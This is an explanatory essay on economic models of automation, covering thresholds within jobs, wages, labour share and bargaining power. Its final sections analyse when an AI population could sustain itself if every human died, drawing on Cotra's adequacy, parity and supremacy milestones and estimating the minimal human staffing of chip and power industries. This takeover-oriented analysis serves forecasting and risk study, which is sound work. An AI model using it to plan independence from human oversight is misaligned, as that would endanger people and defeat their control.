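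Economists who are optimistic about AI's abilities can still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy, is also open to growth above 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company contacted him after he had finished the essay.) Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to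 plan for an economy that doubles in size during the 2030s, possibly more than once.

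## Thresholds inside a single job

A single job can change abruptly as automation nears completion, even if growth in the whole economy does not. A job has only a few tasks, so the last one can be a large part of it. In several models, sudden changes also occur before a job's last task is automated, because automating one task affects how well people do the others or whether automating them is profitable.

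### When people keep one part of a job

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a task made of two sub-tasks. The sub-tasks are complements, but machines can replace people within each one. Growiec compares the case where machines can do only one sub-task with the case where they can do both.

In the bakery, filling an order might consist of packing it and delivering it. With equal weights, the number of orders filled is

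T = [½P^((σ−1)/σ) + ½D^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where P is the amount of packing, D is the amount of delivery and σ is below 1. People work L hours in total and machines work M hours. An hour of machine packing is as good as an hour of human packing, but an hour of machine delivery is worth only m hours of human delivery. If machines cannot deliver at all, m is zero.

While M is smaller than L, people do all the delivery and some of the packing. Once M exceeds L, everyone moves to delivery. If only people can deliver, income then divides as follows:

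capital's income / labour's income = (L/M)^((1−σ)/σ)

As machines multiply, this ratio falls to zero, so labour's share rises towards 100%. Output cannot exceed L·2^(σ/(1−σ)), and growth stalls.

If machines can deliver too, firms start using them for it when M/L passes m^(−σ). From then on,

capital's income / labour's income = m·M/L

This ratio rises without limit, so labour's share falls towards zero while output keeps growing. The table compares the two cases for ten hours of human work, with σ = 0.5 and m = 0.25 (own calculation from Growiec's model).

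| Hours of machine work | Output if only people can deliver | Labour's share | Output if machines can deliver | Labour's share | Output without people if machines can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 67% | 13.3 | 67% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 16 | 80% | 17.8 | 50% | 8.9 |
| 90 | 18 | 90% | 28.9 | 31% | 20 |
| 990 | 19.8 | 99% | 229 | 3.9% | 220 |
| No limit | 20 | 100% | no limit | 0% | no limit |

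Up to 20 hours of machine work, the two bakeries look the same, because even the one with delivery machines gets more from using them for packing. But only the bakery with delivery machines could fill any orders without people.

The more machine capacity has built up before machines take over a human sub-task, the more output jumps when they do. If the delivery machines arrive when the bakery has 20 hours of machine work, output does not change that day, but if they arrive when it has 990 hours, output rises from 19.8 to 229 as soon as the machines switch to delivery.

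Growiec assumes that machine work keeps growing, so he shows that people would no longer hold growth back, but not that the economy could build the extra machines. He also assumes, for simplicity, that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each sub-task. When he relaxes this in an appendix, workers and machines move between sub-tasks gradually, but labour's share still ends at 100% in one case and zero in the other.

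He also acknowledges that firms may split a human sub-task into smaller parts and automate some of them. For example, a van might drive itself along the motorway years before any machine can carry a cake upstairs. Output would then rise in several smaller steps, but the bakery would still need a person to carry cakes upstairs.

### Kodak and Instagram

Growiec illustrates the shift from partial to full automation with two photography companies. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, and decades of partial automation increased its workforce. Instagram started with fifteen people in 2010 and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. Growiec attributes the difference to Instagram providing its whole service "without any human input".

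Instagram shows how few people a digital company can employ, but it is a poor example of full automation. Its users took the photographs, and other companies' workers made the phones and ran the networks. Digital photography also removed the need to make and develop film, rather than automating that work. A fair comparison would count everyone whose work goes into sharing a photograph.

His other pair, Amazon and the bookshop chain Borders, has the same problem. He writes that Amazon puts a book in a customer's hands without human input, but people still pack and deliver books. Warehousing employs millions of Americans, according to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas.

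Growiec also cites his own research with Jakub Mućk, which suggests that capital and labour have become harder to substitute for each other in the US since the 1980s. His model predicts this both under partial automation and in the early stages of full automation, so the finding is consistent with either. Two other studies he cites find the opposite trend.

### Learning one task by doing another

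In Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026), the threshold comes from how people learn. Firms usually hire people for jobs made up of several tasks instead of paying for each task separately. Trammell suggests this may be because doing one task makes a worker better at related ones.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. If an AI learns to write the code, but she is slower at debugging code she did not write, the AI will save her less than half her time.

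Suppose a programmer spends four hours coding and four debugging. If the AI writes the code and she debugs it at 80% of her usual speed, debugging takes five hours, so the AI saves her three hours instead of four. At half her usual speed, debugging takes eight hours and the AI saves her nothing. If she is slower still, she does better to write the code herself. An AI that could also debug would save all eight hours (own calculation from Trammell's example).

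Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects a workflow. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more, because people then no longer need the practice. Machines could take over several tasks at once, including some they had been able to do for years.

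The effect may extend beyond one job. If machines also learn by doing, and can learn from a wider range of tasks than any one person, Trammell expects automating two jobs to have more than twice the effect of automating one.

Trammell sees support for his idea in a randomised experiment from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

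These results support the claim that writing code helps people learn to debug it, but they are much weaker evidence that this is why AI saves so little time. Shen and Tamkin did not measure how quickly people debug code that an AI wrote. They attribute the small time saving to the time participants spent on questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. The four people who let the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, though they scored only 39% on the quiz.

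The experiment also lasted about an hour, involved an unfamiliar library and used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. An experienced programmer may lose much less by handing over the coding, and a better model leaves fewer bugs to find.

### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, automating some of a worker's tasks makes the worker better at the rest, because they have more time for each.

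The value of a job's output is the product of the qualities of its n tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker has h hours, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. Spread evenly, her time gives every task a quality of a·h/n. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, she divides her hours among the rest, and output becomes

θ^k · (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

Automation can raise output even if the machine is somewhat worse at a task than the worker was. Suppose a worker does each of a job's four tasks with a quality of 1, and a machine with a quality of 0.5 takes over one of them. She now has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises from 1 to 0.5 × (4/3)³, or about 1.19 (own calculation).

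Firms can also adopt machines in bundles. Suppose one unit of output is worth $100 a day and each machine rents for $150 a day. The table shows what the firm has left before it pays the worker (own calculation).

| Machine quality | No machines | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $100 | $75 | $61 | −$107 |
| 1.05 | $100 | $99 | $141 | $13 |
| 1.3 | $100 | $158 | $376 | $429 |

As quality rises smoothly past 1, the firm goes from no machines to two. It never uses just one, because the second machine is worth more once the first is in place. Output jumps fourfold, but profit does not jump, because the firm switches exactly when using two machines is as profitable as using none.

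Once three of the four tasks are automated, the worker spends her whole day on the last one and does it four times as well as at the start. Replacing her would lower output unless the machine did the task as well as she now does. But the firm would save her wage, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that this gives firms the strongest reason to invest in automating the last task. Spending $10 million to automate one of 20 remaining tasks only frees some of a worker's time, whereas spending it on the last task replaces the worker.

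Lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, are therefore a greater concern in the essay than management consultants, whose job combines many different tasks. A reader commenting under the essay goes further and predicts that firms will wait until machines elsewhere can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks, then automate the last one and replace the worker overnight. This is plausible where adoption is expensive, but firms have no reason to wait if each machine pays for itself as it arrives.

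As in the σ = 1 case, the worker's remaining tasks are essential but do not cap output, however good the machines become. This is hard to believe for most jobs. A better operating theatre can make up for a poor surgeon only up to a point, and few tasks are done four times better when someone spends four times as long on them.

*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers scanned over 10% faster when they no longer had to take payment. This supports the idea that people do better with fewer tasks. But Jinci Liu, an economist at Stockholm University, finds that when teams doing non-routine work became less specialised, their output rose by 21% and its quality by 4%. She attributes much of this to better communication and exchange of knowledge. Gans and Goldfarb's effect may therefore be stronger in routine work and Trammell's in work that requires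 understanding, but two studies are not enough to establish this.

### Chains of steps

In both models, automating one task affects the person who does the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds thresholds, but they arise because a person can check several AI steps at once.

The model treats a job as a sequence of essential steps. When an AI does a single step, a person must check the result. When it does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last, but the whole chain must be repeated if any step fails.

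In one of their examples, a hard step takes a person 6 minutes and an easy step takes 8. Checking the AI's work after the easy step takes 4 minutes per attempt. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹, where α measures the quality of the AI.

| Quality of the AI (α) | What the firm does | Expected human time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | people do both steps | 14 |
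| 0.5 to about 0.92 | AI does the easy step | 6 + 4/α |
| above about 0.92 | AI does both steps in one chain | 4/α¹² |

Human time starts to fall much faster at each threshold, but it does not jump. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.92 saves less than 4 minutes, while raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves more than 6 (own calculation). The person's job changes abruptly at the second threshold, from doing the hard step and checking the easy one to only checking the final result.

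People are always necessary in this model, under the assumption that someone must spend 4 minutes checking even a perfect AI's work. A firm that trusted its AI might drop the check.

Demirer and colleagues test the model with data on which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. They match this usage to the tasks of more than 850 occupations and to 525 documented groups of business activities. AI steps appear next to each other more often than they would by chance, and people are more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the neighbouring steps. This fits the model, but the data do not show whether anyone runs neighbouring steps as a single chain. The test also relies on a language model to infer the order of the tasks within each occupation.

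### When small thresholds average out

Each of the many jobs in an economy can change abruptly, but the total changes smoothly if the jobs change at different times.

Suppose 1,000 jobs each go from fully human to fully automated overnight, and the dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. The automated share takes about 26 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and never rises by more than about 4 percentage points in a year. If the standard deviation is one year, the same rise takes two and a half years (own calculation). Adding more jobs would not make the curve smoother or steeper, because only the spread of the dates matters.

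Demirer and colleagues show how this averaging can produce the smooth production functions that economists use for whole economies. In their model, no firm can replace one kind of work with another, because every step takes a fixed amount of labour. But firms differ in how well they can use AI. When supervising AI becomes cheaper, more firms find AI worthwhile, so the economy uses more supervision even though no firm has changed its own mix of work. If firms' abilities to use AI are distributed in a suitable way, total production follows the constant elasticity formula with σ below 1.

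The result needs strong assumptions, including that all firms organise work in the same way and differ only in how effectively they use AI. Even so, it implies that many different arrangements of work could produce the same smooth total, so data on the whole economy cannot show whether individual jobs are close to their thresholds.

The thresholds fall close together if jobs need the same improvement before they can be fully automated. If a thousand jobs each lack only a reliable robot hand, one invention could automate them all. AI makes this more likely than earlier machines did, since a new version of one model can reach many firms within days. Learning has a similar effect when experience from one job helps machines do others, as in Trammell's paper and in Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation through data. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that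 better technology usually changes the content of jobs smoothly, but that standardised interfaces between tasks can reorganise jobs suddenly.

However, the thresholds vary between firms. Two firms with the same AI may have different wages, existing equipment or legal duties, and may take years to redesign their jobs. An invention that makes many jobs automatable at once could therefore still lead to gradual automation.

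If all 1,000 jobs in the example are essential to one another, output without people is zero until the last job is automated, so averaging across jobs does not smooth it. With a standard deviation of ten years in automation dates, half the jobs are automated by the middle date, but the last follows about 32 years later on average. Even on a date when each job separately has a 99.9% chance of being automated, the chance that all of them are is only 37% (own calculations).

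## Indispensable work, wages and the loss if people vanished

Economists usually judge how much an economy needs workers by wages and labour's share of income. When automation is almost complete, both can be tiny even in an economy that would stop without people.

### Four measures of how much an economy needs people

Competing firms pay workers what they add to output, so the wage is the value of one more worker. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. The loss if everyone stopped working is output with people minus output without them. In the standard model, output without people is zero until machines do every task. A fourth measure is what people could get by bargaining as one group and refusing to work unless they were paid more.

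The table shows all four for the economy with a million units of capital, σ = 0.5 and A = L = 1 (own calculation, rounded). The whole workforce counts as one unit of labour, so the wage equals the total wage bill. The last column uses a bargaining rule explained below.

| β | Output | Wage | Labour share | Loss if everyone stopped | What people get as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.99% | 100 | 50 |
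| 0.99 | 9,900 | 9,800 | 99% | 9,900 | 4,950 |
| 0.999 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.9999 | 990,000 | 9,800 | 1% | 990,000 | 495,000 |
| 0.99999 | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 |

Between β = 0.99 and β = 0.999, wages rise about 25-fold while the labour share halves. Between β = 0.999 and β = 0.99999, wages fall by a factor of 2,500 while the loss if everyone stopped working doubles. By the time people do only a millionth of the tasks, the wage has already fallen to 1. Automating that last millionth leaves the wage unchanged but reduces the loss if everyone stopped from 1,000,000 to 1.

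The wage can be a very misleading measure of what would be lost if people vanished, because it reflects the value of one more worker, given all the others. When there are far more workers than the remaining tasks require, one more adds almost nothing to output. Water is cheap for the same reason, although nobody can live without it.

At σ = 0.5, the wage is highest when the human share of tasks is 1/√(K+1), or 0.1% here (own calculation). *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves more generally that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that more automation would still raise average US wages. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with a labour share of 66%, just below the 71% (own calculation) at which wages would be highest, so automating more tasks without adding machines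 would lower wages from the start.

### Why wages can collapse before automation is complete

Korinek and Suh model tasks as differing in complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because a brain can only do so much computation, machines will be able to do all of them by a definite date. But if there are tasks at every level of complexity, even if fewer at higher levels, automation is never complete.

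Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Human share of tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | falls by 1% a year, never reaches zero | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | reaches zero after 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | reaches zero after 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | falls quickly, then slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

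In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse when machines can do about 84% of tasks (own calculation), before AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it can do every task people can. By then, the tasks that machines can't do are too few to keep everyone busy, so some workers move to tasks that machines also do. A worker on those tasks is worth exactly as much as a machine, and since workers can change tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage drops 64%, from 1.40 to 0.5 (own calculation).

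Wages can fall steeply. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the automation share reaches 91%.

More machines can reverse the collapse, which is why wages recover in the fourth scenario. As capital accumulates, the remaining human tasks become scarce again and workers return to them. Long-run wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces saving. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, if the human share of tasks falls by 9% a year. If it falls by more than 18% a year, wages collapse permanently (own calculation from their formulas). They write that the labour share approaches one between those rates, but their growth rates imply that it approaches zero, because output grows faster than wages.

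If automation is incomplete and capital has unlimited time to adjust, the wage settles at about 14 when β is 0.9, 1,100 when β is 0.99 and 110,000 when β is 0.999. When automation is complete (β = 1), the wage is 0.5 (own calculation). So in the long run, the wage jumps downwards at complete automation.

In two of their extensions, wages don't show whether people are indispensable. The first adds a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Even in the business-as-usual case, wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, although people still have tasks that no machine can do and the economy would produce nothing without them. In the second, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible slows automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages keep growing exponentially, but the economy gives up almost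 all the output it could eventually have had. Machines could do much of this well-paid work if the government allowed it.

How far wages would fall is much less certain than the collapse of the labour share. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, agrees that full automation would greatly reduce the labour share, but argues that output would rise so much that wages could rise or fall. He objects that Korinek and Suh's final wage depends on which parameter of the production function they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. By his account, Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justifies their choice.

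Trammell compares adding robots to increasing the population. If the number of people and the capital they work with both double, wages stay the same. If robots take a lot of capital to build compared with ordinary equipment, most of the extra capital ends up as equipment, which raises wages. But investors may also move capital from the tools people use to machines that work alone. If those machines improve much faster than the tools, wages fall towards zero.

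### Restrepo's bottleneck and supplementary work

In the standard model, every task is equally important. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, drops this assumption and asks which tasks an economy must automate to keep growing. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts energy and machinery as part of computing power.

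He calls work "bottleneck" if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or its value to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and science. He calls work "supplementary" if its amount can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics as examples.

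Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Since computers can do every task, output can grow without limit, as fast as computing power does. The number of people is fixed, so they can supply only a limited amount of any task. If only people did some bottleneck task, one more unit of it would eventually be worth more than the computing power needed to produce it, and firms would switch to computers.

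This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which people and AI would each specialise in what they do relatively best. Restrepo answers that specialisation stops making sense when one side keeps growing. With specialisation, the economy would have ever more of the AI's work and the same amount of people's work, which is a bad mix if both are bottlenecks.

People can keep doing supplementary work because computing power is worth more in other uses. Suppose a hotel receptionist's work is worth $100 a day and a computer would need $150 worth of computing power to do it. The hotel keeps the receptionist, and this may remain true as the economy grows, because the value of the work stays bounded.

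Automating the bottleneck tasks changes output from a product of computing power and labour to a sum of the two. Suppose output is the square root of the amount done of one task multiplied by the amount done of another, and people can do 100 units of work and computers 10,000 (own calculation).

| | Computers do one task, people the other | Computers can do both |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 5,050 |
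| Output with twice the computing power | 1,414 | 10,050 |
| Output without people | 0 | 5,000 |

In the first column, output is √(100 × 10,000), so people and computers each multiply the other's contribution. In the second, they work on the same tasks, so their contributions add up, and output is half of 100 + 10,000. Restrepo shows that output becomes a sum for any original production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

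A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing power that would replace them, or less if they do supplementary work that no computer does. Wages stop rising with output, so the labour share falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would receive at most about one part in 10²⁶ of total income on these estimates (own calculation).

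Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people did before, and produce more than they had been adding to the AI economy. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without AI, while the collapse is a fall from today's wage. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 with no automation, 1.40 today and 0.5 with complete automation, so workers end up no worse off than without machines but much worse off than now.

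Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say the same about Restrepo's starting point. The zone without AI also needs land and materials, as Restrepo acknowledges. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Benzell gives the example of people who go to the forest for wood and find that a powerful AI has already used it.

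Whether wages fall suddenly depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate a task only when that becomes cheaper than paying people, and wages move smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate the task, firms switch as soon as they learn how. If it was the last task left to some workers, their wage drops at once because they have no other work to move to. Korinek and Suh add that wages can fall more slowly if a task needs specially built machines, because people keep doing some of the task until firms have built enough of them.

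Restrepo also lets computers do all the research. Output then grows 1 + r times as fast as computing power, where r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is one third and computing power grows at 20% a year, output grows at about 27% (own calculation). Growth does not explode, because he assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate instead of letting extra output pay for extra machines.

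### The threshold is essential work

An economy can therefore stop needing people long before machines do everything. Suppose machines do 60% of tasks, including everything involved in power, food, factories and repairs, and produce a million units without help. People do the remaining tasks, in live music, hospitality and crafts, and add 200,000 units. The automation share is only 0.6, but if everyone left, output would fall by 17%, which is also the labour share (own calculation). In the earlier economy with β at 0.9999, the labour share is just 1%, but output without people is zero.

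Production can therefore continue without people only once every essential task is automated. In the standard model, that means every task, because all tasks are essential when σ is 1 or below.

Thompson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about growth. They doubt that AI could fully replace athletes, since people watch sport to see human effort and achievement. But they think this hardly matters, because output can grow without limit if AI can do a sufficient set of tasks. They would define AGI as AI that can do those tasks, rather than all human work.

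However, Restrepo's bottlenecks can include tasks that are not essential. Benzell treats a task as a bottleneck if σ is 1 or less, but Restrepo's definition is broader. In the constant elasticity formula, the value of a task held fixed rises without limit as the others grow, whatever σ is. At σ = 2, every task therefore counts as a bottleneck, although the economy could still produce if any one of them were missing (own calculation).

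The opposite case matters more for AI's independence from people. Fradkin reports that people at the conference where Restrepo presented his chapter used "bottleneck" for small steps, such as giving an AI a bank account number. An economy that becomes a hundred times larger may not need any more of these steps, but it could still stop if nobody did them. Restrepo's model excludes such fixed requirements by assuming that output doubles or halves when all inputs do. Thompson and colleagues question that assumption for other reasons, including scarce materials and changes in people's spending as they get richer.

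He ends his chapter by writing that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Removing half of the workers is not enough to test whether an economy still needs people, because an almost fully automated economy can lose most of its workers with little effect and still need the rest.

### Work that computers may not be able to do

Restrepo's conclusion requires that computers can do all bottleneck work at some finite cost. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, supposes that computers could do some essential physical work only at infinite cost. If mental and physical work each have a weight of one half and σ is 1, the labour share settles at 50% instead of zero. With σ below 1, the share would approach 100%, as in Growiec's model when people keep one part of a job.

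Bara also works through an example in which physical work can be automated but needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work. Computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, when the labour share falls to zero. The ten-million-fold difference therefore delays complete automation by about 80 years, or by 40 if computing power grew twice as fast. However, Bara's economy has only about half a million full-time workers. With four billion, both dates would come about 45 years later (own calculations).

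If everyone left in year 50, Bara's economy could still do a little physical work with its very expensive machines, but an economy with no machines for physical work would produce nothing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed", because someone has to check what AI systems do. Without enough checking, they produce work that looks useful but isn't, which reduces the capital stock. People would therefore move into setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability. They would be indispensable only if AI systems could not verify each other's work, since otherwise verification is one more task to automate. Even then, the need for verification could remain a good reason to keep people in charge, because they are the ones who would suffer from unchecked work.

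Thompson and colleagues also expect a long period in which machines can do work that people still do more cheaply, so people would keep those jobs without being essential to them. They cite a study of computer vision which estimates that employing people will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

### What people could bargain for as a group

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a rule for dividing what several parties produce together. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

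Suppose all people form one party, the owner of all the machines is the other, and neither can produce anything alone. People add nothing if they join first and all of output if they join second, so their average contribution is half of output, as is the owner's. The number of tasks people do doesn't change this. With a million units of capital and β at 0.9999, people get about 495,000, although their wages would be only 9,800.

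In the version of the model where workers may do any task, people alone could produce 1 unit by hand. This raises their payment by half a unit, so the increase is barely visible in the table.

At complete automation, machines produce a million units of output without people. People add 1 unit whether they join before or after the machines, so bargaining gives them 1. Their bargained share falls from half of output to almost nothing when the last tasks are automated, though their wages may have collapsed long before. Once output is the sum of what machines and people produce separately, the total wage bill, the loss if everyone stopped working and the amount people get by bargaining are all equal (see the last row of the table).

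The equal split requires people to act together. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) models a union as a single bargain between a firm and all its workers, and contrasts it with workers bargaining individually. If billions of workers joined separately in random order, they would together get about 3.7% of output at β = 0.9999, because most would add very little, joining after enough others had arrived to do the remaining tasks. If ownership of the machines were also spread among very many people who bargained separately, workers would get only their wages, or 1% of output (own calculations).

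Power may also belong to only some people. Korinek and Suh describe an economy in which workers differ in the most complex task they can do. As automation advances, a shrinking minority earns rising wages, and everyone else earns as little as a machine. If only 1% of people can do the remaining tasks at β = 0.9999, output is about 500,000. Those specialists together get half of it, and the other 99% together get less than 1 (own calculation).

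The Shapley value also treats every order of joining as equally likely, which gives both sides the same ability to hold out. The outcome of a real strike would depend on who could wait longer. Without production, people run out of food within weeks, while idle machines may last for years. If the owner had stockpiles and people did not, people could get much less than half even though the economy still needed them.

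## Is an AI's dependence on people all-or-nothing?

In the standard model, an economy needs at least a few people until machines can do every essential task. An AI population might likewise need at least a few people until it could do every task essential to its survival.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this end point, a self-sufficient AI population, as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

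Surviving for a while on spare parts would not count, because the copying has to continue until it approaches hard physical limits. Ability alone would not count either. Suppose AI could build and repair power stations, but people still did that work. If everyone died, the AI might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra expects such gaps to be brief. In her essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

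Whether an AI population passes this test depends on what it can produce without people, not on how fast the economy grows while people are still there. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, growth can explode even though output would be zero without people. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to become much more capable very quickly, but she leaves that rapid improvement out of the definition to keep the threshold low.

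To pass the test, though, the machines must produce enough to offset their own wear, which the fully automated economy with A at 0.2 could not do.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra describes the stages a sector of the economy might pass through as AI automates it. She defines them by what the sector would lose if its people, or its AIs, suddenly disappeared.

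- **Adequacy** is the first point at which removing all the people costs less than 100% of output.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AIs costs more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would increase output.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people, so the harvest would be zero. If people had to farm without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

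In the standard model, the economy with nine units of capital and one unit of labour produces 10 units of output with nine tenths of its tasks automated. Without machines, people could produce 1 unit by hand, a loss of 90%. Without people, the loss is 100% until machines can do the last task, when it drops to 10%. Adequacy and parity therefore arrive at the same moment (own calculation). Supremacy never arrives, because people in the model cannot reduce output. In chess, Cotra's example of supremacy, a human partner is only a hindrance.

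Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything from chip factories to power stations. When she wrote the essay in April 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might have reached it. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because nobody would hand over research, a power station or a mine to AIs that could only just manage it.

Parity cannot come before adequacy, since removing the AIs can never reduce output by more than 100%. A forecast of parity by some date is therefore also a forecast of adequacy by that date. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Cotra's median date is early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Her forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that the AI industry could produce something without people by mid-2032.

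### The argument in four premises

The first half of the analogy between the growth models and an AI's independence comes down to four premises:

1. An AI population needs a list of functions, from mining to chip-making to repair.
2. Each function is essential.
3. Machines either can or cannot do each one.
4. So independence arrives only when machines take over the last function on the list.

### What an AI population needs

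Today's AI systems certainly depend on many functions. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that they run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and that countless parts of the grid break and need replacing. The processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Many steps in that chain have only a few suppliers, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably also kill itself.

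Cotra's list starts with keeping the power on and the buildings standing. To increase their numbers, the AIs would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations.

Some of the jobs that AIs would have to do to survive without people do not exist yet. Cotra expects the AIs to eventually need new sources of energy and raw materials, ways to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against geomagnetic storms. An AI population that had taken over every job people do today could still fail thirty years later when a mine ran out. To last indefinitely, it would also need to be able to learn jobs that nobody has done before.

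The list could also become much shorter. Cotra imagines AIs eventually running on microscopic machines, like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says this might even happen while people still work in the mines. A superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in a laboratory to make such machines. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something like this, but that it might take decades.

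Each technology depends on its own set of functions, but a change of technology can eliminate the need for most of them at once. Counting the mining and chip-making jobs people still do would give no warning of a breakthrough that made those jobs unnecessary.

### Functions an AI could do without

An AI population could do without everything outside the "core" of Rebelo's model, the part of the economy that reproduces the machines. Some functions inside the core can also be replaced by ones that robots can perform. Fine handwork is the usual example of something robots can't do, and Lee thinks human hands might always have an advantage at some tasks. But he also says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

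It is less clear how much an AI population could save by being small. A thousand copies need far less electricity and far fewer chips than a billion, and could perhaps use older kinds of chips that are easier to make. But a small chip industry still needs nearly every step that a large one does. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* conversation, doubts that anyone can separate the chips and energy AI uses from the rest of the economy, because thousands of components go into them. Lee adds that the sites are far apart. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile and the mine needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

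Suppose the smallest workable chip and power industry had 5,000 sites, each needing one person on duty at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the industry would need about 21,000 people however little it produced. If one crew could look after ten neighbouring sites, the industry would need about 2,100 people (own calculation, with an invented number of sites).

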